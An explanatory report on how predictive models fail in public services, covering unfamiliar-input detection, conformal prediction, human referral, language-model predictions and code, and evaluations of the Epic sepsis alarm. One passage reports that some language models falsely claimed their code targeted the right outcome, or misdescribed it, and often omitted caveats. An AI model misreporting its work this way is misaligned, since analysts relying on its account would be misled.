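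A system can fail to flag unfamiliar inputs even when they are easy to distinguish from its training data. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits and then tested it on pictures of clothing. The network's uncertainty separated digits from clothing with an AUROC of 0.97, but it still assigned high confidence to some of the clothing pictures. If unfamiliar cases are rare, most of a detector's flags may also be false alarms.

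In the largest recent comparison, *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 methods for detecting unfamiliar images on 56 versions of one image-recognition network, ResNet-50, using eight sets of such images. All the versions learned from the same photographs but by different training methods. No detection method was best for every version. The pairing of detection method and version accounted for 21% of the variation in the results, far more than either did alone.

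In these tests, detection of inputs outside a model's knowledge improved with the model's accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard version, then got slightly worse as accuracy rose further. A developer who upgrades a model therefore cannot count on the old detector working as well as before. Several of the highest-ranked methods performed best on the standard version, on which researchers usually develop and test them.

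Krumpl and colleagues also found that unfamiliar and difficult are separate problems. These are the average AUROCs for two of the methods.

| Task | Model's own confidence | Activity inside the network (GRAM) |
|---|---|---|
| Tell unfamiliar images from familiar ones the model got right | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Tell unfamiliar images from familiar ones the model got wrong | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Tell its right answers from its wrong ones | 0.85 | 0.50 |

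Low confidence doesn't distinguish hard cases from strange ones. GRAM can detect the strange ones but is no better than chance at finding ordinary mistakes, so a system that has to catch both needs two detectors. The study mainly tested one type of network, though a smaller check on another type gave similar results. It also used photographs, which are very different from benefit claims.

A detector that examines only the inputs cannot identify concept shift, because the patients may look the same as before.

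The opposite mistake is to treat every case far from the training data as unanswerable. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained six neural networks on 1,200 points from a wave that spreads out in rings. The points lay between 1 and 2.2 units from the centre, and the networks were then asked for the wave's height between 2.2 and 4 units. Because the wave repeats, anyone who has worked out its formula can answer 56.3% of those distant questions from the part of the cycle that the training data covered. A program that searched for formulas found the right one and answered them almost perfectly.

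The networks' average error on the same questions was 4.43, although the wave stays between −1 and 1. They disagreed with one another by less than a quarter of that amount, so their disagreement greatly understated the error. A detector based on distance rejected all the distant questions. It also tended to rank the answerable ones as less trustworthy than the others, because they were, on average, farther from the training data.

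The example uses only one artificial function, and the researchers gave the search program the sine function it needed. When they removed the sine, the program returned a wrong formula without a warning, though the formula's poor fit to the training data revealed the error. Nobody has a formula for who will commit fraud or survive surgery. The example still shows that distance from the training data measures only how little direct evidence the data provide about a new case. Whether the answer can be known also depends on whether somebody understands the process well enough to apply that understanding to the new case.

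### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a range or set of answers that contains the truth at a chosen rate. For example, a hospital that predicts how long patients will stay and wants to be wrong no more than 10% of the time would choose a rate of at least 90%.

1. It sets aside 99 past patients whose records played no part in training. These are the calibration cases.
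2. It runs the model on them and notes the size of each error in days.
3. It sorts the 99 errors and takes the 90th smallest, which might be 3 days.
4. For each new patient, it gives the model's prediction plus or minus 3 days.

The method takes the 90th error because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Imagine placing the new patient's error in line with the other 99. If she resembles the calibration patients, her error is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. With *n* calibration cases and an error target of *α*, the rank is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, and the guarantee is

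chance that the range contains the truth ≥ 1 − *α*

For a diagnosis, the error can be 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true condition. If the 90th smallest error is 0.7, the set for a new patient includes every condition with a probability of at least 30%. For a patient with a 95% probability of pneumonia, the set contains only pneumonia. For a patient with 45% for pneumonia, 40% for heart failure and 15% for a blood clot, it contains the first two, and the doctor can see that the model's output does not settle which is correct.

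The guarantee is attractive because it holds for any model, however complicated or badly calibrated, though a poor model produces wide ranges. But the argument assumes that the new patient is as likely as anyone else to take any place in the line, and this assumption fails under distribution shift.

Eniolade tested this with the kidney models, setting the thresholds on 60 Indian patients with a 90% target. On 61 more patients from the same hospital, the sets contained the correct answer 80% to 98% of the time, though chance could explain the lowest figure in samples this small. In Boston, they contained it only 21% to 25% of the time. One model gave every Boston patient a single confident answer and was right for 23.7% of them, the same score it would have got by telling all 97 that they had the disease. Another returned an empty set for just over half the patients, which is a useful warning,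 but not one that every model will give.

The guarantee is also an average, so it can hold while a whole group goes badly served.

| | Share of patients | Ranges that contain the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 95% |
| Group B | 20% | 70% |
| Everyone | 100% | 90% |

The hospital has met its target, since 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, but patients in group B face six times the error rate of those in group A. The hospital can fix this by calibrating each group separately, which gives each group its own 90% guarantee but widens the ranges for group B. To do so, it has to know which groups to check, and each group needs at least nine calibration cases before the 90% rule gives any limit, and many more for a stable one.

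Averages are also a problem when an agency automates the cases that get a single answer. Suppose the question is whether a patient has a disease, and for half the patients the set is "yes or no", which always contains the right answer. The sets can then be right 90% of the time overall even if the single answers, which the software would act on, are right only 80% of the time.

### Sending uncertain cases to a person

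In selective prediction, the system handles the cases it is confident about and abstains from the rest, which usually go to a person. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) describes such a scheme for mammograms, in which the software refers the scans it is not certain about to a radiologist.

The threshold for accepting an output determines how much work is left for people. Sikar, Garcez and colleagues (2024), in *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?*, propose a very strict threshold, under which the system accepts an output only if it is closer to the typical correct output for its class than any recorded mistake was. People therefore also have to check many correct outputs.

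Abstaining when confidence is low can make the remaining decisions less accurate. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) examines systems that rank things, such as patients waiting for care or films to recommend. Under its theorem, raising the confidence threshold never lowers accuracy if, and only if, there is no band of confidence in which the outputs are more accurate than those above it. Removing such a band lowers the average accuracy of the outputs that remain.

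Whether such bands appear depends on why the system is uncertain. Doku predicted film ratings and used the number of past ratings to measure confidence. The table gives the typical error, in stars, after the system withheld its least confident predictions.

| Predictions withheld | New users | Later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.057 | 1.027 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.021 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.035 |

Predictions for new users were weak because data was missing, so counting the data identified them. Predictions of later ratings were weak because tastes had changed. Much of the data on people with a long history was out of date, although they looked like safe cases. Adjusting the threshold on recent data did not help, because the cases were ranked in the wrong order. Disagreement within an ensemble was a better guide and reduced the error from 1.024 to 1.001.

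The differences are small, and the evidence of failure comes mainly from this one set of film ratings, but the same problem could plausibly occur elsewhere. For example, a fraud model trained on thousands of past claims of one type would show the highest confidence on claims of that type, even if fraudsters had just learned to imitate them.

Doku also sorted 10,000 hospital cases into 12 care pathways. The software was right 35% of the time overall, but 86% when its confidence was at least 0.6. Accuracy rose steadily with confidence, so abstaining on low-confidence cases worked as intended. But only 8% of cases passed that threshold, so people would have to decide the other 92%.

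Screening programmes can save far more work. In a simulation of liver cancer screening, *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening* found that sharing the scans between software and radiologists cut the workload by 54.5% without a meaningful loss of sensitivity.

Such savings depend on people doing well on the cases they receive, but those cases may be hard for everyone. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, the model is confident about 800.

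| Who decides | Errors in 800 confident cases | Errors in 200 uncertain cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 24 | 76 | 100 |
| Person alone | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Model, with uncertain cases to the person | 24 | 40 | 64 |

The person is wrong 5% of the time overall but 20% of the time on the 200 referred cases. A planner who applied the overall rate to those cases would expect 10 errors there and 34 in total, but the combined system makes 64. That is far fewer than the model makes alone but more than the person makes alone, and the person's workload falls by 80%.

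Experts struggle with some cases. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* reports that in Norway's breast screening programme, where two radiologists read each scan, 23% of the cancers that screening found had been flagged by only one of them. The rate could differ among scans that a model would refer to experts. Before launch, an agency can test its staff on a sample of the cases that the model would refer and compare their answers with the eventual outcomes.

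Referring a case to a person helps most when the person can get information that the model could not. A doctor can order another test, and a benefits official can phone the claimant. If the person has only the same noisy record as the model, the referral adds a delay and the person may do no better. Waymo's car in Austin referred a question about the school bus to a person, who gave the wrong answer.

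## Do more capable general-purpose models remove these failures?

Most of the software described so far does one job and learned it from one set of records. A general-purpose language model has learned from medical textbooks, court rulings, research on biased data and much else, so it might avoid mistakes that a narrower model makes. Officials already use such models to read files, as the Home Office does in asylum cases. Patients and doctors ask them for recommendations, and Fortune (2026) reports that an AI system in Utah prescribes medicine without a physician involved. Analysts also ask language models to write the code for predictive models, which an agency may then apply to thousands of people.

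Greater knowledge should help with some of the earlier faults. A language model can read case notes containing details that a form has no box for, identify spending as a poor measure of medical need, or recognise a disease that appears only once in a hospital's own records. But it cannot supply a fact that nobody wrote down. Michigan's benefits system did not register that Marie Noon was disabled. A language model might have found this in a doctor's letter, but without one it would have had to get the information from her or guess. More knowledge also cannot reveal whether a detained defendant would have returned to court, or how many crimes in one neighbourhood never led to an arrest.

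### Choosing what to predict

Zhang and Coston examined whether language models deal with decision dependency, which occurs when past decisions shape the recorded outcomes. They tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, six in August 2026 and five newer ones in September. Each request described a dataset, showed ten sample rows and asked for code to train a predictive model. The three datasets covered child-welfare calls, patients whom a health system might enrol in extra care, and jobseekers who might get training. In each case, the agency needed to know what would happen to people if it did not help them.

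The researchers wrote seven versions of each request and sent each version to every model 30 times. The barest version gave no hint about past decisions. Three used ordinary language to explain how the agency would use the predictions and that its help might change outcomes, and two of these also described the target. One stated the target and the main assumption in mathematical notation, and another told the model to train only on people who had received no help. The fullest version gave the target, the assumption and the procedure.

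The table shows how often the code aimed at the right outcome.

| Request | Models | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | Older | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| No hint | Newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Simplest plain description | Older | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Simplest plain description | Newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Full instructions | Older | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Full instructions | Newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

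The newer models nearly always got the target right when given a few sentences about how the decision worked. Without that explanation, results varied widely even among the newest models. Claude Opus 5.5 got the child-welfare target right in 24 of 30 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in none. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did best on employment because that dataset is famous in research on cause and effect, so their training text probably discussed how to handle it. Models will not have that advantage with an agency's own data.

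The mistake would barely change most predictions in the healthcare data, where fewer than 1% of patients had enrolled. It matters far more in the child-welfare data, where the agency had investigated about half the calls. If the investigated families were otherwise typical, a model trained on everyone would estimate the average risk of another referral at about 20%, although the risk without an investigation was 30%.

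The newer models' explanations were often better than their code. Without a hint, their responses described the problem but left it uncorrected in 57% of child-welfare cases, 40% of healthcare cases and 14% of employment cases. A warning that the predictions did not show what would happen without help appeared in all 21 of these employment responses and 63 of the 86 child-welfare ones, but only 25 of the 60 healthcare ones. An analyst who sees the problem discussed could easily assume that the code solves it, especially as experts tend to accept an AI assistant's choices.

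The newer models made false claims of success less often. Given a plain description, the older models wrongly claimed to have predicted the right outcome, or misdescribed their code while making that claim, in 8% of responses, compared with 2 of 1,350 for the newer models. But even correct code often came without an important caveat. When the request simply said to train on people who had received no help, only 21% of the newer models' responses named any assumption behind that method, such as ignorability (that the data include everything important that staff acted on).

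An AI judge scored the responses, and its verdict on the code matched an author's in 104 of 105 checks on the main sample of newer models' responses. Nobody ran the code, so the experiment measured whether it aimed at the right target, not how accurate its predictions were. The fault also has a standard fix, which makes the test easier for a model trained on text that describes it. The healthcare data used cost as the outcome, so even a response with full marks would have predicted spending instead of illness.

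### More knowledge or more information

Language models can also make predictions about people directly. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) tested whether a language model's general knowledge alone helps to predict reoffending. The model's predictions explained nothing beyond what the recorded facts about the defendants already explained. Those facts were themselves poor predictors, so the model had little useful information.

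New information can improve predictions even when a model's greater knowledge does not. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) studied a low-security correctional facility, where the recorded facts were also weak predictors of who would reoffend. AI readings of written exchanges there were a powerful predictor. The two studies covered different people and used different methods, but both results would be expected if the main limit was the information in the file.

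An older comparison was less favorable to the models. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) tested three language models on short descriptions of 1,000 Florida defendants. None did better than the majority vote of untrained people recruited online, and the best came close to COMPAS. All three predicted reoffending more often than the records showed it. Attaching a photo of an unrelated person made the predictions more accurate, apparently because including any image changed how the models responded. Later models may well avoid this problem, but they would still have the same few facts about each defendant, and their predictions would still be scored against arrests rather than crimes.

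*Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou, 2026) compares a language model with a traditional model on 471 clients of a charity that works with people living on the streets. Both models predicted which of four levels of housing each client would reach. The last column shows the average gap between accuracy for each race or gender and accuracy for all clients.

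| Model | Accuracy | Average group gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 61% | 7.1 points |
| Large Llama model, not trained on the clients | 23% | 1.2 points |
| The same model, trained on the clients | 70% | 7.1 points |
| The same, with summaries of case notes | 69% | 2.1 points |

Without local training, the large model did no better than random guessing, which would get 25%. A smaller Llama model rose from 33% to 62% when the prompt highlighted each client's best housing placement in earlier years, which was the most useful predictor in the random forest. The models lacked information about which facts mattered locally, and a conventional method supplied it with little effort.

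The trained language model scored nine points higher than the random forest, and adding the case notes narrowed the gaps between groups with almost no loss of accuracy. These results are promising, but the test group had only about 70 people, so the nine-point difference amounts to about six clients and could be chance. The figures for separate groups are even less certain.

### Against doctors and judges

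The strongest results for language models come from tasks where the file contains most of the information needed for the decision. *Superhuman performance of a large language model* (2024) is an early version of a study that *Science* published in April 2026. The study compared an OpenAI model with experienced doctors on real patients from a Boston emergency room. At triage, when the least information was available, the model's diagnosis was correct or nearly correct for 67.1% of 76 patients, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for the doctors, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. The reviewers did not know which diagnoses came from the model, and the researchers did not clean up the records before giving them to it.

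The model was well over a year old when *Science* published the study, so newer models may do even better. The researchers caution that they tested only reasoning from text, and they want trials that measure what happens to patients. Better diagnosis is valuable, but a hospital also has to decide whom to treat first and whom to send home.

The legal evidence is even more one-sided. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) used GPT-5 to repeat an experiment in which 61 US federal judges decided whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a car accident. Under Nebraska law the injured passenger would get $750,000 for pain and suffering, while Kansas law capped the sum at $250,000. Versions of the case differed in the court, the place of the accident and which party seemed more sympathetic. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time. The judges did so 52% of the time, about the rate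 expected by chance. Sympathy influenced neither the judges nor the model.

Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, and only older models without step-by-step reasoning fell slightly below the judges. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with a war crimes appeal, in which GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, which had swayed the 31 judges who took the same test.

"Correct" here means following legal doctrine. Posner and Saran point out that a judge may have good reasons to depart from it, particularly when the law sets a flexible standard. The file also contained settled facts and every statute and case that the parties cited. A bail judge, however, has to predict what a defendant will do, and even careful reading can't determine that.

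Results are more mixed in everyday triage. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models' decisions with doctors' decisions about 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital. Agreement on urgency ranged from 0.18 to 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The models also erred in different directions. Qwen 3 recommended admission for many patients whom doctors had not admitted, while GPT-5 in its fast mode missed more than three-quarters of those whom doctors did admit. Switching models could therefore raise or lower a hospital's admissions even if its patients stayed the same.

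That study judged the models against doctors' decisions, so some disagreements may have been the doctors' mistakes. Its models also date from 2025. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 gave an acceptable level of urgency 89% of the time on written questions about breathing problems. It still recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, and Grok 4.1 did so in 11 of 50.

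### Right once or right every time

A model that answers a question correctly once may not do so again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 sets of four, and each set repeated the same kind of task with different names, wording or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The paper used these answers to calculate how often a model would get all four questions in a set right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

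| Model | Single answer correct | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models averaged 86% on the stricter test. Some drop is inevitable, because 16 correct answers are harder to get than one. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had fallen at random, it would have given 16 correct answers in a row only 70% of the time. It did much better because it made most of its errors on the same few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right.

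The difference matters when an agency must treat similar people alike. Suppose two models each decide 90% of claims correctly, and two claimants have identical files.

| | Claimants get different answers | Accuracy if the majority of three tries decides |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at random on 10% of tries | 18% | 97% |
| Always wrong on the same 10% of files | 0% | 90% |

The first model gives different answers to almost one in five pairs of people with identical files, and an auditor who reruns a wrongful refusal will usually get the right answer and see no problem. But running each case several times and taking the majority answer removes most of its errors. The second model always gives identical files the same answer, so repetition does not help the people it gets wrong. A traditional predictor such as logistic regression can only make errors like the second model's, because it always gives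 the same score for the same inputs.

Real claimants rarely have identical files, so consistency across different wordings matters too. Among the top 12 models, most sets with any error had errors on only one of the four questions. Models from different companies often failed the same question. In one set, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question and did well on the other three. Using a second company's model to check the first may therefore catch fewer mistakes than expected.

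Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that some models had failed, so these figures do not estimate error rates in a benefits office. Visual mistakes caused 73% of the wrong answers. On text alone, the top nine models got all 16 answers right in 83% to 97% of sets. Letting Gemini 4 Carbon reason for longer raised its consistency on mathematical and rule-following tasks from 55% to 98%, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. An agency can therefore improve results on typed files by paying for more reasoning, but the benefit is likely to be much smaller for scans and photographs.

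People are also inconsistent. One person working alone answered 91% of the original questions correctly, but nobody tested people on repeats. If the federal judges followed the law equally often in every version of the car accident case, two randomly chosen judges would have disagreed half the time. GPT-5 would have applied the same rule to every litigant.

Small changes in how a health case is described can still change a model's response in worrying ways. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that included the case of a man with suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT Health showed a link to a crisis line in all 16 responses when the request described only his symptoms, but in none of 16 when it added normal test results. In borderline cases, a remark from family or friends that played down the symptoms raised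 the share of changed recommendations from 3% to 13%, though nearly all of them remained medically acceptable.

The same study shows that an average can mislead in the other direction. ChatGPT Health's poor overall score on emergencies came from only two scenarios, and 28 of the 33 misses were for one patient's worsening asthma. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, it missed none in 128 responses.

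### Invented facts and stated confidence

A language model can fill a gap in a file with a plausible but false detail, which researchers call hallucination. In the Greek study, between 2% and 10% of each model's outputs were unusable, some because they named clinics that did not exist and others because they were in the wrong format. Models can also answer a more familiar question instead of the one they were given. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model had solved the well-known version of an altered puzzle or accepted a false premise. A claims file with one unusual detail could lead to the same mistake.

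Posner and Saran found no invented facts in GPT-5's legal reasoning, in a task where the model was given all the sources. Giving a model the documents and requiring it to quote a passage for each statement should make invented facts easier to catch, because software can check whether each quotation appears in the documents. That check will not reveal an important fact that the model left out.

A model's stated confidence can help in deciding which outputs to check, and it was a good guide to which of Yamin and colleagues' cases were emergencies. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), leading models estimated how often AI agents would succeed at cybersecurity tasks, with average errors of only 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. But those models were given other agents' results, and a new claimant's file contains nothing comparable. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) examined how models describe risks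 to readers in words. Their wording was generally consistent but did not match the probabilities well, and they were even worse at describing uncertainty. Giving them better statistics did not solve the problem.

Zhang and Coston asked the six older models how confident they were that their child-welfare code had dealt with past decisions, and let them answer "not applicable" if the code did not attempt this. When asked for a percentage, the models answered "not applicable" for 75% of the responses with the wrong target and 13% of those with the right one, so their answers helped to identify bad code. But in 331 of 1,260 cases, a model answered "not applicable" when asked for a percentage, then chose a level of confidence for the same code when the question offered words instead. An agency that uses stated confidence to decide which cases a person should check therefore needs to keep the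 question fixed and test the answers against known outcomes.

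## How much can one model's measured accuracy vary? The case of a hospital sepsis alarm

Testing a model against known outcomes requires choosing which people, outcomes and moments to count, and those choices can greatly change its measured accuracy. For example, researchers have repeatedly tested the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital alarm, and the overall AUROCs they report for its two versions range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.94.

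Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About a third of the people who die in US hospitals have it. Early treatment with antibiotics and fluids saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague and doctors miss many cases. Epic Systems sells medical records software that serves 54% of US patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, so it was well placed to offer an automatic warning.

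Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018. That version is a logistic regression that scores each hospital patient from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using a second version and more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the first (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

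### Version 1 in Michigan

Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for version 1. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and got 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). With an alert threshold of 6, the counts were as follows.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
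| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The alarm missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only one alert in eight was right.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had trained version 1 on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, an imperfect proxy because billing habits differ between hospitals and departments. It also dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. But he objected that a model trained this way learns to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise,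 when they recognise it.

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic said the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital does before launch and had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag as many possible cases as it can. That is a fair point about the number of false alarms, but the AUROC does not depend on the threshold, and a higher threshold would have missed more than the two-thirds of cases the alarm already missed. Epic also pointed out that the alarm had flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not get antibiotics in time. These are the patients an alarm is meant to find, and they made up about 1 in every 38 alerts.

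Michigan's result was typical. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of version 1 and found an average AUROC of 0.65. One of the three covered more than 800,000 stays at nine hospitals, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis. The model scored 0.54 and 0.56 in the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 in two where fewer than 5% did. This is probably because hospitals with a lot of sepsis also have many other very ill patients, who are harder to tell apart from those with sepsis, and not because of the sepsis rate itself.

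### When the alarm follows the doctor

A sepsis score can rise because a doctor already suspects sepsis, a problem researchers call label leakage. The doctor orders a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, and starts antibiotics. Both go into the electronic record, and because version 1 used antibiotics as an input, the score goes up. A few hours later the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. This counts as a correct prediction made hours ahead, although the model gave the doctor no new information.

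Leakage alone can make a program look accurate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. Doctors order antibiotics for 40 of these patients before they meet the sepsis criteria, and for 95 of the other 950 patients to treat ordinary infections. A program that flagged everyone with an antibiotic order would have a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 90% and an AUROC of 0.85. If it were judged only on the time before each order, it would flag nobody and its AUROC would be 0.5.

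*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of version 1's measured accuracy came from leakage. The study scored the model three times on 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital, each time with an earlier cut-off. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria.

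| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay, including after sepsis began | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any order suggesting that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Every row uses the same patients and the same model. The AUROC fell furthest, to 0.53, when the researchers counted only scores from before the first blood culture order. It was 0.61 when they used the first order for fluids as the cutoff instead. This makes sense, because doctors often order a culture when they already strongly suspect sepsis.

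Leakage explains only part of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47. An earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less information, since fewer test results have come back. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nurses' assessments, age and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If predicting earlier lowered the AUROC of Epic's model by the same 0.09, leakage accounts for roughly the remaining 0.06 of its 0.15 drop.

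The 0.47 may also slightly understate the model's accuracy. Each patient was judged by their highest score in the period that counted. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria after 5 hours, while the others typically stayed for 86, so unless a doctor's order ended the period early, patients without sepsis had far more chances to record a high score. Even allowing somewhat for this, the result is no evidence that version 1 could find patients whom Michigan's doctors had not already noticed.

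### Version 2 in four health systems

Version 2, which Epic released in 2022, combines many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before. Epic replaced the billing codes with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires signs of organ damage around the time doctors order cultures and antibiotics. Hospitals can also retrain the model on their own records, which Epic calls localisation.

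Wong and colleagues tested localised copies of the alarm in four US health systems, using 227,091 hospital visits, 7,401 of them with sepsis. For each health system, they found the threshold at which the alarm caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
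| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Typical warning | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

Version 2 outperformed version 1 in all four systems and at every threshold. Across those systems, version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%.

Leakage also appears to be a much smaller problem. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors use to check for sepsis), the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 and stayed at 0.80 or above. However, the alerts were live during the study, so some may have prompted doctors to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so they may have caused some alerts to be counted as correct. Rates of sepsis did not change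 after the launch, which suggests that this effect was small.

Copying another hospital's alert threshold is risky. A score of 20 is above Michigan's threshold of 14 but far below the 37 used at Emory in Atlanta. Michigan would miss many more cases if it used 37, and Emory would get many more false alarms if it used 14. Alerts can also be unreliable where the model ranks patients well. MetroHealth's copy had the highest AUROC, but sepsis was so rare there that only one alert in five was correct, compared with one in four in Oregon.

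The 60% figure leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if a blood count is not yet back, so the researchers excluded anyone who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. In Michigan this removed 30% of all sepsis cases. The alarm caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of the total.

### One score per patient or every score

A patient who stays for three days gets almost 300 scores. Most studies reduce these to one result per patient, but the staff on the ward see each alert as it arrives. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compares counting per patient with counting per prediction on the same 31,951 visits to the three Tufts Medicine hospitals around Boston. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the visits.

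For the per-patient test, the researchers took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began. For patients who never had sepsis, they took the highest score of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends as a starting point, 14.5% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so there were about six false alerts for every true one.

The per-prediction test follows the patient through the stay.

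1. Two hours after admission, take the highest score so far.
2. Check whether sepsis begins within the next eight hours.
3. Move forward an hour, take the highest score from the latest two hours, and check again. Repeat this until the stay ends.
4. Calculate the AUROC separately for each hour of the stay, then average the results, giving more weight to hours with more patients.

By this method the AUROC was 0.62. Only 4% of alerts were right, which is 24 false alerts for every true one.

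The per-prediction test finds more false alerts because it includes those from earlier in a patient's stay. Suppose a patient's score passes 25 on Monday morning, on Tuesday night, and again three hours before sepsis begins on Wednesday. The per-patient test covers only the last eight hours, so it records one success. The per-prediction test also counts the Monday and Tuesday alerts, both as false. The per-patient test also favors the model because visits without sepsis typically lasted under five hours, compared with almost seven days for those with sepsis, so most patients without sepsis went home before they could set off many false alarms.

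Hospitals often mute an alert for a while after it goes off. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.53. Suppose an alert goes off at 6 a.m. and sepsis begins at 3 p.m. The alert is an hour too early to count as correct. Alerts from 7 a.m. would count, but the system is muted until 2 p.m. This is dangerous if the nurse dismisses the first alert. But that alert still helps a nurse who examines the patient at 6 a.m. and keeps monitoring her, so 0.53 probably understates how useful a muted alarm is.

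The Tufts study is a preprint from one regional health system, and it tested the standard model without localisation. Other per-prediction results are higher. Wong and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for predicting whether sepsis would begin within four hours. Mass General Brigham, another health system based in Boston, got 0.84 over eight hours with a localised copy. Localisation probably explains part of the difference, and the averaging method may explain more of it. Most sepsis in the Tufts data began within 12 hours of arrival, so a model can raise its AUROC a lot by giving higher scores early in a stay. The Tufts method removes that advantage by comparing patients only with others at the same hour of their stay.

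The share of correct alerts was also low outside Tufts. In Wong and colleagues' four-hour test, only 2% to 4% of scores above the threshold were right, even with localised models. Staff who get that many false alarms may start to dismiss every alert, a problem known as alert fatigue. Muting reduces interruptions but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

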